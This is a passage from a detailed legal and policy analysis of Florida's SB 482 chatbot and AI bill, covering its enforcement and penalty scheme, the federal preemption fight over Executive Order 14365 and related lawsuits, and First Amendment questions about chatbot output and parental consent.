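Under the Florida Senate's February text, the department could have investigated in response to her letter or on its own initiative if it had "reason to believe" someone had broken the rules. Investigators could have questioned witnesses under oath and subpoenaed records, such as the boy's chats and the company's advertising categories. The company would have had at least five working days to ask a court to narrow or cancel the subpoena. If the company ignored the subpoena, the department could have asked a court to order it to comply.

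The bill's wording closely follows the power the department already has under FDUTPA, set out in the Florida Senate's *501.206 Investigative powers of enforcing authority* (2024).

A company that deliberately evaded an investigation, or hid or destroyed records, risked a penalty of up to $5,000 a week plus legal costs. Over a full year, the weekly penalty could reach $260,000, slightly more than the maximum for five violations of the bill's main rules. A company with hundreds of violations to hide might have found it cheaper to stall until a court intervened. A weekly penalty also suits a continuing offense, such as refusing to appear, better than a single act, such as deleting a file.

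After investigating, the department could have notified the company in writing and offered it time to correct the violation. The bill did not clearly require this notice, because it also let the department sue whenever it had reason to believe a platform was breaking the rules. The department could have sought civil penalties, compensation for consumers and a court order to stop the conduct. The bill treated any platform that let a minor hold an account as doing business in Florida, which would have made it harder for a company based elsewhere to dispute the court's jurisdiction.

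### The 45-day cure period

The Florida Senate's January text gave companies no time to correct a violation before a lawsuit. The February text let the department grant a cure period of 45 calendar days. In deciding whether to grant it, the department could consider the number and frequency of violations, the likelihood of injury to the public, and the safety of people or property. If the company corrected the violation and proved it to the department's satisfaction, the department could no longer sue over that violation, but it could send a letter warning that the company would get no cure period next time.

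The app in Tampa might not have qualified for the 45-day cure period, because the bill ruled one out if a platform had wilfully or knowingly disregarded the user's age. A company that had the boy's real birth date on file could have faced a lawsuit at once, but one that had only been reckless about his age could still have received the 45 days. The rules on bots and data had no such exclusion.

The bill did not define a cure, and some violations cannot be cured. For example, a company that has sold users' conversations cannot undo the disclosure. A drafter should offer the cure period only for violations that a company can reverse, such as a missing notice, which an operator can add quickly.

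A cure would have stopped only the department's lawsuit. The boy could still have sued through his mother, and her lawyer would have wanted to see whatever the company had admitted to the department. According to the Florida Senate's analysis, a linked bill, SB 7030, would have exempted from public records information that the department received through a notice of violation or an investigation. The exemption would have made companies more willing to be frank and protected the children whose chats were in the files. SB 7030 died in the House on the same day as SB 482, according to the Senate's bill history.

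### What following a technical standard would have counted for

The February text also let companies show the department that they followed recognised standards for managing AI risks. It listed the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and ISO 42001 with only a comma between them, as if they were one document, so a company could not have told whether it needed to follow one or both. The Florida Senate's February staff analysis made the same mistake, calling them "a standard". The NIST framework is voluntary guidance from a federal agency. ISO 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems, and an outside auditor can certify that a company meets it.

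Following them would not have been a defence. A company could only submit the evidence for the department's "consideration", and the bill did not specify how much weight to give it. Under the rules for children, the evidence was relevant only to the duty to take reasonable measures against harmful material. It could include chat logs, the status of parental controls and the company's procedures for responding to signs of harm. Such evidence would not have helped the app in Tampa, which had failed to get a parent's consent.

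### The penalties

The Florida Senate's March text left the enforcement rules as they stood in February, and the refiled bill, SB 2-D, kept the same scheme.

| | Children's accounts | Bots | Personal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault that the department must prove | Knowing or reckless violation | None stated | None stated |
| Civil penalty per violation | Up to $50,000 | Up to $50,000 | Up to $50,000 |
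| Punitive damages | For a consistent pattern of knowing or reckless conduct | None stated | None stated |
| Claim by the user | Up to $10,000 | None | None |

FDUTPA's usual maximum penalty is $10,000 per wilful violation, and SB 482 would have raised it to $50,000. A 2024 Florida law on children's social media accounts already had the same $50,000 penalty, punitive damages and $10,000 claim for the child, according to the Florida Senate's January staff analysis.

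The fault requirement is harder to justify. Under the Florida Senate's *501.2075 Civil penalty* (2023), a violation of FDUTPA is wilful if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. Recklessness is usually harder to prove because it means ignoring a serious risk, not just failing to notice one. SB 482 therefore made a case about a child's account harder to win than an ordinary consumer case, yet let the department penalize a missing bot notice without proving fault.

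Under the bill, a florist could have owed up to $50,000 per violation if a software error stopped its notice from appearing, while a companion app that carelessly admitted a 13-year-old would have owed nothing. A court might have read a fault requirement into the rules on bots and data, but the children's section includes one, which suggests that the omission was deliberate. Applying FDUTPA's "should have known" test to all three sets of rules would fix both problems.

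A child's own claim would have covered up to $10,000 in damages, plus court costs and reasonable lawyers' fees. The one-year deadline ran from when the person complaining knew, or reasonably should have known, of the violation. Only someone acting for a "minor account holder" could sue, so a person who learned of the violation after turning 18 might have had no claim. The bill left other legal remedies open, so a family could still have brought a much larger lawsuit like Megan Garcia's.

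### Two hundred accounts without consent

If the operator of a companion app knows that some of its Florida account holders are minors and keeps their accounts without parental consent, it has knowingly disregarded their ages. It therefore cannot have a cure period, which is time to correct a violation before enforcement.

If each account is one violation, civil penalties could reach 200 × $50,000, or $10 million. If every child also sues and wins the maximum, private damages would add 200 × $10,000, or $2 million. The total is $12 million before legal fees and any punitive damages, which the bill did not cap. FDUTPA's usual ceiling would have limited the civil penalties to $2 million.

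But the bill never defined a violation as one account. The table shows what happens under other readings if the accounts stay open for 30 days and each child has three conversations a day and only one private claim.

| What counts as one violation | Violations | Maximum civil penalties | Total with private damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each account | 200 | $10 million | $12 million |
| Each account on each day | 6,000 | $300 million | $302 million |
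| Each conversation | 18,000 | $900 million | $902 million |

A court would probably have counted violations by account, because the consent rule concerns who may hold one. The department could have argued for counting by day, since the bill prohibited a minor from "being" an account holder as well as becoming one. Counting by conversation suits the notice rules well but not the consent rule. If 1,000 Florida customers used the florist's chat while the notice was broken, and each missed notice was a violation, the maximum penalty would be $50 million.

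A judge could have awarded far less than any of these sums, but the bill gave no guidance on choosing an amount. This uncertainty would have mattered most in settlement talks, because a company facing a possible $900 million penalty might pay a great deal to settle rather than let a judge decide the amount.

Other Florida laws set penalties more precisely. The state's price-gouging law allows $1,000 per violation but no more than $25,000 in any 24 hours, according to Public.Law's *Fla. Stat. 501.164*. The motor fuel marketing law, reproduced in Public.Law's *Fla. Stat. 526.311*, counts each day as a separate violation and caps the penalty at $250,000. SB 482 kept a definition in its section on likenesses that counts each commercial transaction as a violation. For children's accounts, a drafter could count each account as one violation, add a smaller daily penalty starting on the date of the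 department's letter, and cap the total.

### CCIA's objection to the penalties

In its January letter, CCIA objected to the "layered" combination of civil penalties, punitive damages and private lawsuits. It called the "knowing or reckless" standard undefined and highly subjective, and predicted litigation over companies' intent. It argued that smaller companies would suffer most because they could least afford long legal disputes. CCIA preferred clear guidance, enforcement led by a regulator, and a chance to correct honest mistakes before facing punishment.

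The February text met the last of these requests in part, since the department could grant a cure period but did not have to. The bill had always reserved the civil penalties for the department, so a regulator was already the main enforcer. The February text gave little clear guidance. Its "letters of guidance" were only notices that a company would get no further cure period, and did not explain what the law required. The layers also remained, with the same maximum sums.

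CCIA's complaint about the "knowing or reckless" requirement was weak, because courts regularly apply both terms and the requirement protects companies that make honest mistakes. The better objection was that the rules on bots and data did not include this requirement. CCIA was right about small companies, because one maximum penalty could close a one-person business and the bill did not tell judges to consider a company's size or ability to pay.

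CCIA still opposed the bill in April. In its statement in The Capitolist's *Tech Trade Group Raises Concerns Over Florida AI Bill of Rights* (2026), it criticised vague definitions, compliance burdens and conflicting state laws but did not mention penalties. The cure period may have eased its concern about penalties, although a short press statement is weak evidence of that.

### Who should be able to sue

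NewsRadio 92.3's *Florida Senate Advances State AI Bill of Rights* (2026) reports that Senator Carlos Guillermo Smith and other critics questioned at the January hearing whether the attorney general was the right enforcer. The bill concentrated power in that office even more than FDUTPA does. FDUTPA also lets local prosecutors, called state attorneys, bring cases in their own areas and lets consumers sue in some circumstances, but SB 482 allowed only the department to sue under FDUTPA.

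A single enforcer, such as an attorney general, can apply unclear rules consistently and ignore trivial mistakes. It can also subpoena a company's records before suing, which a parent cannot do. But an attorney general has other priorities and may prefer to sue a famous company rather than a small app with worse safeguards. The attorney general can also use existing law against AI companies, so a new statute is most useful where it helps people whose cases the office has no time to pursue.

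The child's claim partly filled that gap. Few lawyers would take a $10,000 case for a share of the damages, but the provision on fees could have made such a case worth bringing. Allowing these claims alongside the department's lawsuits was reasonable, because the cap on damages limited what a weak claim could cost a company.

Adults had no equivalent right to sue. If a company sold a man's conversations about his divorce, he could only complain to the department and hope it acted. He should have been able to sue, but a legislature should narrow the data rule first, or customers could sue ordinary shops over routine deliveries.

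### The cost of enforcement

The January staff analysis listed the bill's effect on government spending as "None", which was implausible because enforcing the bill would take staff. The February analysis corrected this, reporting that the department had asked for $987,062 to hire four attorneys and two financial investigators, who would have screened complaints, investigated new technologies, drafted rules and handled lawsuits.

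In April, the Florida Senate's analysis of SB 2-D again predicted extra work but said the department probably had enough resources to do it. SB 2-D kept the same enforcement duties, but the analysis did not explain why the department no longer needed six new positions.

Even the February request looks small for the job, since six people would have overseen companion platforms, almost every business with a chatbot and almost every business that uses AI. The request included no software engineers, although the department might have had to establish what a chatbot was "capable of" or whether a company had really deidentified its data.

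Twenty maximum penalties would have brought in more than the department requested, but FDUTPA penalties go into the state's general revenue. Under the price-gouging law, the enforcing authority keeps the penalties to pay for more consumer enforcement. The same arrangement under SB 482 would have given the department a steadier budget but also a reason to seek large penalties, so funding the six positions directly would have been safer.

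## Establishing that a state may act despite Trump's order

Eleven days before Leek filed SB 482, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directs federal agencies to challenge or discourage state laws on AI. States could still pass such laws, although some people took the order to mean that they couldn't. The order would not have cancelled any section of SB 482, but it might have led to a lawsuit against Florida or cost the state federal money.

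### How federal law displaces state law

The Supremacy Clause, in Article VI of the United States Constitution, makes the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties the supreme law of the land. When state law conflicts with any of these, judges must follow the federal law instead, which is called preemption. The clause does not grant any new power to make law, so a federal rule preempts state law only if whoever made the rule had the authority to make it.

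Congress has the widest authority because it can regulate interstate commerce, which includes most online services. It can preempt state law expressly, for example by barring states from regulating chatbot accounts. Federal law also overrides state laws that conflict with it. If Congress had prohibited companies from showing a minor's chats to anyone, a platform could not have obeyed that rule and also given Florida parents copies, so the federal rule would have prevailed. Congress can also regulate a subject so thoroughly that it leaves states no room, but no federal statute does this for chatbots.

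A federal agency can preempt state law only with power that Congress has given it, and normally only through a binding regulation. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) tried to block state rules on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court struck down that attempt, reasoning that an agency cannot stop states from regulating a subject it has no authority to regulate itself. A policy statement has less force than a regulation because it only explains how an agency reads the law.

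A president can direct federal agencies by order but cannot make law for the states unless the Constitution or Congress has granted that power. President George W. Bush told state courts in a memorandum to give effect to an international court's ruling on certain Mexican prisoners. Texas refused, and in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the Supreme Court held that the memorandum did not bind the state.

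JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ’s New AI Litigation Task Force* also distinguishes Trump's order, which relies on executive power alone, from the Airline Deregulation Act and the Clean Air Act, which Congress passed. The article lists three steps before the order can affect a state law: the Commerce Department refers the law to the Justice Department, the Justice Department sues, and a court grants an injunction. The order does not actually require the referral, but the state law does stay in force until a court blocks it.

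### What the order directs agencies to do

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), contains six main instructions, including one to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency.

| Who must act | Task | Deadline | Effect on a state law by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court | 10 January 2026 | None until a court rules |
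| Commerce Department | Publish a review identifying "onerous" state AI laws | 11 March 2026 | None |
| Commerce Department | Deny some broadband money to states with those laws | 11 March 2026 | None, but the state may lose money |
| FTC | Explain when federal consumer law preempts state laws that alter AI models' truthful outputs | 11 March 2026 | None, and a court may disagree |
| FCC | Consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models | 90 days after the Commerce review | Preemption only if the FCC adopts a valid rule |
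| White House advisers | Recommend a federal statute that preempts conflicting state laws | None | None unless Congress passes it |

The task force's only job is to challenge state laws. The order suggests arguing that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations preempt it, but also allows any other ground the attorney general finds. LawAI, a legal research institute, reads this as permission to use whatever legal basis the Justice Department can come up with.

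The broadband conditions and the FCC's deadline depend on the Commerce review. The order does not define "onerous", but the review must at least identify laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs and laws that may unconstitutionally force companies to disclose information. SB 482 did not require models to alter truthful outputs. Its hourly bot notice was more open to challenge because it made companies deliver a message, which raises a separate First Amendment question.

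The broadband money comes from the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment programme (BEAD), which Congress funded with $42 billion in 2021. The order would deny states with onerous AI laws the "non-deployment" funds, which are meant for purposes other than building networks, such as teaching people to use the internet. It would do so only as far as federal law allows, which may not be very far. Congress can attach conditions to grants, but an agency needs authority from Congress to add its own, and a state could argue that a 2021 broadband statute gives no authority to punish states for their AI laws.

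The order also tells agencies to consider whether they can refuse other discretionary federal grants to states with conflicting AI laws unless those states sign a binding agreement not to enforce the laws while the grant lasts. If Florida had signed one, the Department of Legal Affairs could no longer have sought SB 482's penalties of up to $50,000. A child could probably still have sued for up to $10,000, because the state does not bring that claim. A legislature that expects federal pressure therefore has an extra reason to let people sue.

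### What the child-safety exception covers

The order mentions children twice. Its opening section calls for a national framework that ensures "children are protected". Section 8 bars the advisers from recommending that Congress preempt "otherwise lawful" state laws on child safety. The same exemption covers state laws on AI computing and data centre infrastructure, on the state's own purchase and use of AI, and on other topics to be determined.

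This exception covers only the recommendation for a federal statute. The sections on lawsuits, the Commerce review and funding contain no exception for child safety, so under the order the Justice Department could still challenge a child-safety law and the Commerce Department could still call one onerous. Even the recommendation offers states little protection, because Congress can ignore it. Florida also could not have sued to enforce the exception, because the order creates no rights enforceable against the federal government.

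Much of SB 482 also fell outside the exception.

| Part of SB 482 | Would section 8 have protected it in the recommendation? |
|---|---|
| Children's accounts with companion chatbots | Yes, as child safety |
| AI tools in schools | Probably, as child safety or, in public schools, as the state's own use of AI |
| Public contracts | Yes, as state procurement |
| Hourly notices from bots | Probably not, because they were for users of every age |
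| Personal data | No, for the same reason |
| AI-made likenesses | No |

A federal statute that followed the recommendation could therefore have left the rules for children in place while preempting those on bots, data and likenesses. Putting the children's rules in a separate bill would protect them best, because opponents would then have to attack a child-safety law directly rather than a broad AI law that includes child-safety rules.

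### Where DeSantis was right

DeSantis gave his fullest reply to the order in a speech at Florida Atlantic University shortly after Trump signed it. According to Fox Business' *DeSantis says Florida can regulate AI despite Trump’s executive order*, he said that "an executive order can't block states". He argued that Congress can preempt state law on certain issues by legislating under Article I of the Constitution, but a president cannot do it by order.

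He was right about the order, and Alan Butler, who leads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties group, reached the same conclusion that week. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes his argument that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws or ban state regulation of AI.

Besides Congress, a federal agency can stop a state with a valid regulation, and a court can strike down a state law under the Constitution even without a federal statute on the subject. The order's threat of lawsuits relies on the courts.

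DeSantis addressed one such lawsuit, a challenge under the dormant Commerce Clause. Courts infer this limit on states from Congress's power over interstate commerce. It bars a state from discriminating against out-of-state businesses or burdening interstate commerce far more than the local benefits justify. DeSantis did not expect the Justice Department to bring such a case against Florida, but thought the state would be "well positioned to prevail" if it did.

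That was a fair prediction for the rules on children, which treated Florida and out-of-state companies the same and protected only Florida residents. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law against selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, although most of the affected farms were in other states. By the same reasoning, Florida can probably require an out-of-state app to ask a Florida parent for consent.

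The rule on personal data would have been harder to defend because its broad wording would also have restricted dealings with suppliers in other states. A court might have found this burden excessive compared with the benefit to Floridians. The narrower data rule that would have suited ordinary businesses would also have been easier to defend in court.

Older federal statutes would have given companies better preemption arguments than Trump's order. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 requires online services aimed at children to obtain verifiable parental consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13, and it bars inconsistent state liability. SB 482 also required consent, so the two laws were mostly consistent. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act limits state claims against online services over content that other people provide. It might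 have helped a platform whose user had written a harmful character description, but it probably would have helped less if the platform's own model had written the harmful reply.

DeSantis also said that the White House was encouraging states to do much of what Florida planned, and Leek said that his bill fitted what Trump wanted. The order only partly supports these claims. It does not encourage states to pass child-safety laws, and only prevents one recommendation from proposing to preempt them. It also invites the Commerce Department to identify state laws that promote innovation, but few people would have considered SB 482 such a law.

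They had a better reason for confidence, because SB 482 had no rule comparable to Colorado's law against "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unfair treatment of protected groups by AI systems. The order singles out that law and claims that it may force models to produce false results, so SB 482 was an unlikely first target.

### The case for one national rule

The order's main argument is that 50 sets of state rules make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups. The attorney general repeated this argument in *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), the Justice Department memorandum that created the task force. Before signing the order, Trump wrote on social media that "there must be only One Rulebook" if America is to keep its lead in AI. CCIA cited the patchwork of state laws when it opposed SB 482 in January and again in April, and the Speaker of the Florida House,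 Daniel Perez, also favoured leaving AI regulation to the federal government.

Differing state definitions do burden companies, which have to compare each product with each state's definition before they know which duties apply. Google can assign lawyers to that work more easily than a firm with five employees can. SB 482 would have added slightly to this burden, because Leek dropped the definition that matched California's and set no minimum size for the companies the bill covered.

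Still, Trump's description of the burden does not fit SB 482. He objected to involving 50 states in an "APPROVAL PROCESS", but the bill did not require a company to seek Florida's approval before releasing a chatbot. A company can also often offer the same product in every state by following the strictest rule, for example by showing notices at the shortest interval any state requires. The serious difficulty comes when two states require opposite things. For example, SB 482 would have required platforms to delete a child's data after closing an account. If another state had ordered them to keep the same records for investigators, companies would have had to treat children differently by state.

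The argument also supports a national rule more than no rule. In September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general asked Congress to create a comprehensive framework for AI development, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (2026). So officials who enforce state laws can also want federal rules. But Congress had not passed a general AI law by early December 2026, and waiting for one would not have made Florida's children safer.

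A state can pass its own AI law and still limit the patchwork of differing state rules. The statute could copy another state's definitions where they are sound and accept compliance with an equally strict rule from elsewhere. It could also provide that a section lapses once federal law protects people at least as well. With these provisions, CCIA would probably still have opposed SB 482, but it would have lost a good argument against the bill.

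### The lawsuits since January

The attorney general created the AI Litigation Task Force on 9 January 2026, a day before the deadline. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which promotes free markets, noted that the Justice Department was the only agency to finish its task on time.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law on 9 April, and the Justice Department joined the case on 24 April. The department's move appeared to be the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since Trump's order, according to the law firm Proskauer (2026). Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported that the department did not immediately say whether the case was part of the task force's work.

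The Justice Department argued that Colorado's law violated the Equal Protection Clause, which limits discrimination by the states, rather than relying on either of the grounds that the order suggests. In its view, the law forced companies to prevent unintentional differences in outcome by race and sex, while excusing some discrimination meant to advance diversity. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues suggest in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* that the case could encourage private challenges to other state AI laws. The equal-protection argument would have been of little use against SB 482, which did not require companies to consider race or sex.

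No court ruled on Colorado's law before the state replaced it. Broadband Breakfast reports that Governor Jared Polis signed a version based on notices on 14 May, and that EPIC complained it removed many safety and testing requirements. The lawsuit may have contributed to Colorado's retreat, but legislators had been trying to amend and delay the law before the Justice Department became involved. The episode shows that a state can lose much of a law while the legal question remains open.

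A Minnesota case is more relevant to child safety. The state banned AI "nudification" tools, which produce fake nude or sexual images of real people. The bill passed with near-unanimous support, and xAI sued on 29 July, three days before the law took effect. According to *Attorney General Ellison files opposition to latest X.AI attempt* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026), the court denied a temporary restraining order against the law. xAI then asked for a preliminary injunction, which would block the law for the duration of the case.

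On 18 August the Justice Department filed a statement of interest, which lets the government give its views without becoming a party. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports that the department invoked Trump's order and argued that Minnesota's definition of intimate body parts was wider than the federal one, giving the example of an AI-generated image of a shirtless man in a swimming pool. The department also warned that excessive state measures could harm national and economic security. But it took no side on the injunction, according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota’s nudify ban*, and after a hearing on 19 August the judge said he would rule soon.

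The filing confirms that the child-safety exception does little to restrain the Justice Department in court. Minnesota's law protects children as well as adults. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, an advocacy group, estimated that xAI's chatbot Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including roughly 23,000 of children. But the department objected to the law's breadth, not to its protection of children, so a narrow rule on parental consent would have given it less to criticise.

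In November the Justice Department created another AI task force, this one to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). It is also the department's main link to the White House's Super Intelligence Force.

### Missed deadlines and withheld money

The other agencies moved more slowly. *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (Axios, 2026) reported on 24 April that the Commerce review, the broadband conditions and the FTC statement were all more than a month late. The Washington Legal Foundation found the review still unpublished in late June, and Broadband Breakfast's 29 November account of the year's federal moves mentions no such review. Without the review, there is no official list of onerous laws and the FCC's 90 days do not begin.

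On 1 July, the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. The proposal treats it as an unfair or deceptive practice for companies to secretly distort their AI systems' outputs, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026). The FTC (2026) says a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". If a state forced a company to give false answers, the company would be deceiving its customers, which federal law prohibits.

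The theory has some logic, since no company can obey both a state order to deceive and a federal ban on deception. But a policy statement cannot prove that a particular state law requires deception. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026) told the FTC that it could not preempt state AI laws that Congress had not displaced, and EPIC said much the same. The theory would not have applied to SB 482 in any case, because the bill's notices would have truthfully told users that they were talking to a machine, and its rules on harmful material required protection for minors, not false answers.

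The broadband money has been the slowest part. On 6 March the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which is in charge of it, delayed guidance on how states could spend $21 billion and which states might be ineligible, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026) reported that NTIA's head, Arielle Roth, told a House subcommittee in June that the guidance would come "this summer".

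In early September the NTIA set aside part of the money for a new round of network building. Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026) reports that the agency left other uses to later guidance. The next day the agency said the guidance was not coming right away, according to Neenan (2026), in *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*. At the end of the month three Democratic senators, two Republicans and an independent were still asking for the guidance, according to Keith (2026), in *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*.

 

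The delay affected states with and without AI laws. Until the NTIA publishes its conditions, it has no announced test for denying a state money over an AI law. A budget committee may still hesitate to risk a grant of unknown size. Before a vote, a sponsor should find out how much non-deployment money the state expects and what that money would fund.

A dispute in California shows how such pressure can work outside AI. Advocacy groups urged the state to refuse $1.4 billion in broadband money because they feared the conditions would preempt state regulations (Neenan, 2026, *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions*). California took the money but said it still wanted to enforce its rules, including those on net neutrality (Neenan, 2026, *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*). The FCC failed to block such rules by regulation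 in 2019, but a grant condition could reopen the dispute over them.

In June, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warning. Tech Policy Press (2026) reported that 29 states had enacted AI laws in the first half of 2026. It suggested that federal pressure might have reduced the number of states acting but had not dramatically reduced the number of laws. Some of that pressure was informal and required neither a court nor a published list. Axios reported that the White House had intervened in Republican-led states to change AI bills it disliked.

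### Attempts in Congress

Congress could settle the question, but in 2025 Republicans tried and failed twice to block state AI laws, first through Trump's summer spending bill and then through the annual defence bill. On 20 March 2026 the White House published the four-page recommendation that the order had called for. Axios described it as more a list of priorities than a concrete plan.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. As introduced, it would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast notes that it would preserve protections for minors, state procurement rules, generally applicable laws, and rules for those who deploy or use AI. Almost all of SB 482 would have survived, because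 its main duties lay outside those three areas and the act explicitly protected rules for children.

Trahan's revision of 19 November would protect states further through "floor preemption", under which federal law sets a minimum and overrides only weaker state laws. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes the revised bill and two other major proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of AI models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, and none had become law by 4 December.

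The three proposals differ in how much they would require of companies. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months.

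These proposals concern the most advanced models, so they would not replace a state law on companion chatbots. But they suggest that preemption has lost support in Congress since 2025, and Democrats take control of the House in January 2027. A state could wait a long time for Congress to forbid its law or make it unnecessary.

Floor preemption would still cause disputes, because someone has to decide which law is stronger. Suppose Congress set a floor for companion chatbots that required crisis referrals but gave parents no access to conversations. SB 482 would have been stronger on parents' powers and weaker on crises. If courts compared the laws rule by rule, Florida could have kept parental access while companies also followed the federal duty to refer children to help. If courts compared the laws as a whole, the outcome would have been unpredictable, so a federal drafter should specify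 rule-by-rule comparison.

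## Testing the bill against the First Amendment

Companies could have challenged SB 482 under the First Amendment regardless of what Congress or the president did about state AI laws. The amendment bars the government from abridging "the freedom of speech", applies to the states through the Fourteenth Amendment, and protects readers and listeners as well as speakers.

Trade groups often sue before a law takes effect and ask for a preliminary injunction. The judge then has to predict who will win, which is why many rulings on child-safety laws find only that a law is "likely" valid or invalid.

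### How strictly a court examines a law

If a law affects speech, judges ask whether it is content-based. A law is content-based if it applies because of a topic or message, as a ban on amplified political speeches does, or if legislators passed it because they disliked what people were saying. Otherwise it is content-neutral, like a ban on amplified sound after midnight. The first two tests in the table are as Judge Branch (2025) stated them in *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Uthmeier*, a federal appeals court order on Florida's 2024 social media law.

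| Type of law | What the state must show |
|---|---|
| Content-based (strict scrutiny) | The law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest |
| Content-neutral (intermediate scrutiny) | The law advances an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and does not burden substantially more speech than necessary |
| Compelled factual disclosure | The information is factual and uncontroversial, and the duty is reasonably related to a legitimate interest and not unduly burdensome |

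Most laws fail strict scrutiny, and many survive the other two tests.

Courts normally treat an order to deliver a message as content-based, but the test for factual disclosures is an exception. The Supreme Court created it in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about a lawyer whose advertisement promised clients they would owe no fees if they lost but did not mention court costs. But in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court ruled against a California law that made unlicensed pregnancy centres state in their advertisements, sometimes in several languages, that they had no medical licence. Although the statement was true, the Court found the requirement unjustified and too burdensome.

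### Whether a chatbot's output is speech

Florida could have regulated a chatbot's replies much more freely if they were not speech. The best-known ruling on whether they are speech came in Megan Garcia's lawsuit over her son's death. On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando rejected First Amendment arguments for dismissing several of Garcia's claims, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025).

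Character Technologies had argued that the First Amendment barred the whole suit. It compared the case to earlier ones that blamed suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and on the game Dungeons & Dragons. "The medium makes no difference," its lawyer wrote, according to Courthouse News. Conway replied, in a passage quoted by Legal Newsline, that the defendants had failed to explain why "words strung together" by a language model are speech.

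The judge said she was "not prepared" to call the chatbot's output speech "at this stage", so the company could raise the argument again with more evidence. She also held that the company could rely on its users' First Amendment right to receive the chatbot's words, according to an Associated Press report republished by The Free Speech Center at Middle Tennessee State University.

For SB 482, the holding on users' rights matters more. A child who cannot open an account can neither read the chatbot's replies nor write to it. The child's messages are speech under any view, so Florida could not have avoided the First Amendment by citing Conway.

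Legal writers disagree about whether AI output is speech. In Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?*, Anika Collier Navaroli relies on the argument that a language model combines words by probability, without intent to communicate. Barthold's *AI and the First Amendment* (2026) argues that the output is speech and that treating it otherwise would let the government decide what AI may generate. FIRE, a free-speech group, calls Judge Conway's analysis "cursory" on its page about *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*.

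Barthold's argument is stronger. No one at a chatbot company chooses a particular reply, but readers can learn from words that nobody intended, and they lose something when the state removes them. If the output had no protection, a state could forbid chatbots to criticise its governor. If it were protected, companies could still be liable for fraud or defamation, as people can be for their own speech.

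The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed Conway's ruling, which does not bind other trial judges. In July, Columbia Journalism Review found that courts had still given no definitive guidance. That month a court refused to dismiss a defamation suit against Google over its AI's false statements (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026). But defamation suits can also succeed against human authors, so such a case can proceed without settling whether AI output is speech.

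The next ruling on this question may come from Florida. A widow whose husband died in a shooting at Florida State University argues that OpenAI cannot use the First Amendment as a defense, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The state's attorney general has also sued OpenAI over ChatGPT. In *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, Calvert (2026) expects other plaintiffs to imitate the attorney general's case. Apparently no court had ruled on a state's companion chatbot law by early December 2026.

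### Requiring a parent's consent

The Supreme Court decision most helpful to the companies is *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). California had banned the sale or rental of violent video games to anyone under 18, although parents could still buy them for their children. The Court struck down the law 7–2. It applied strict scrutiny and found that the state's studies showed at most a correlation between violent games and aggression, not that the games caused harm. It also rejected the argument that games deserve less protection because they are interactive, an argument Florida would probably have made about chatbots.

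Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in the majority opinion that a state may help parents enforce their own decisions, but this does not mean it can stop children from hearing or saying anything until a parent agrees. By that reasoning, SB 482's consent rule would probably violate the First Amendment.

Florida has a more helpful precedent in the litigation over House Bill 3 (HB 3), its 2024 social media law. HB 3 bans accounts for children under 14 on certain platforms and requires a parent's consent at 14 and 15. CCIA and NetChoice, another technology trade group, sued to block it. The case has gone back and forth:

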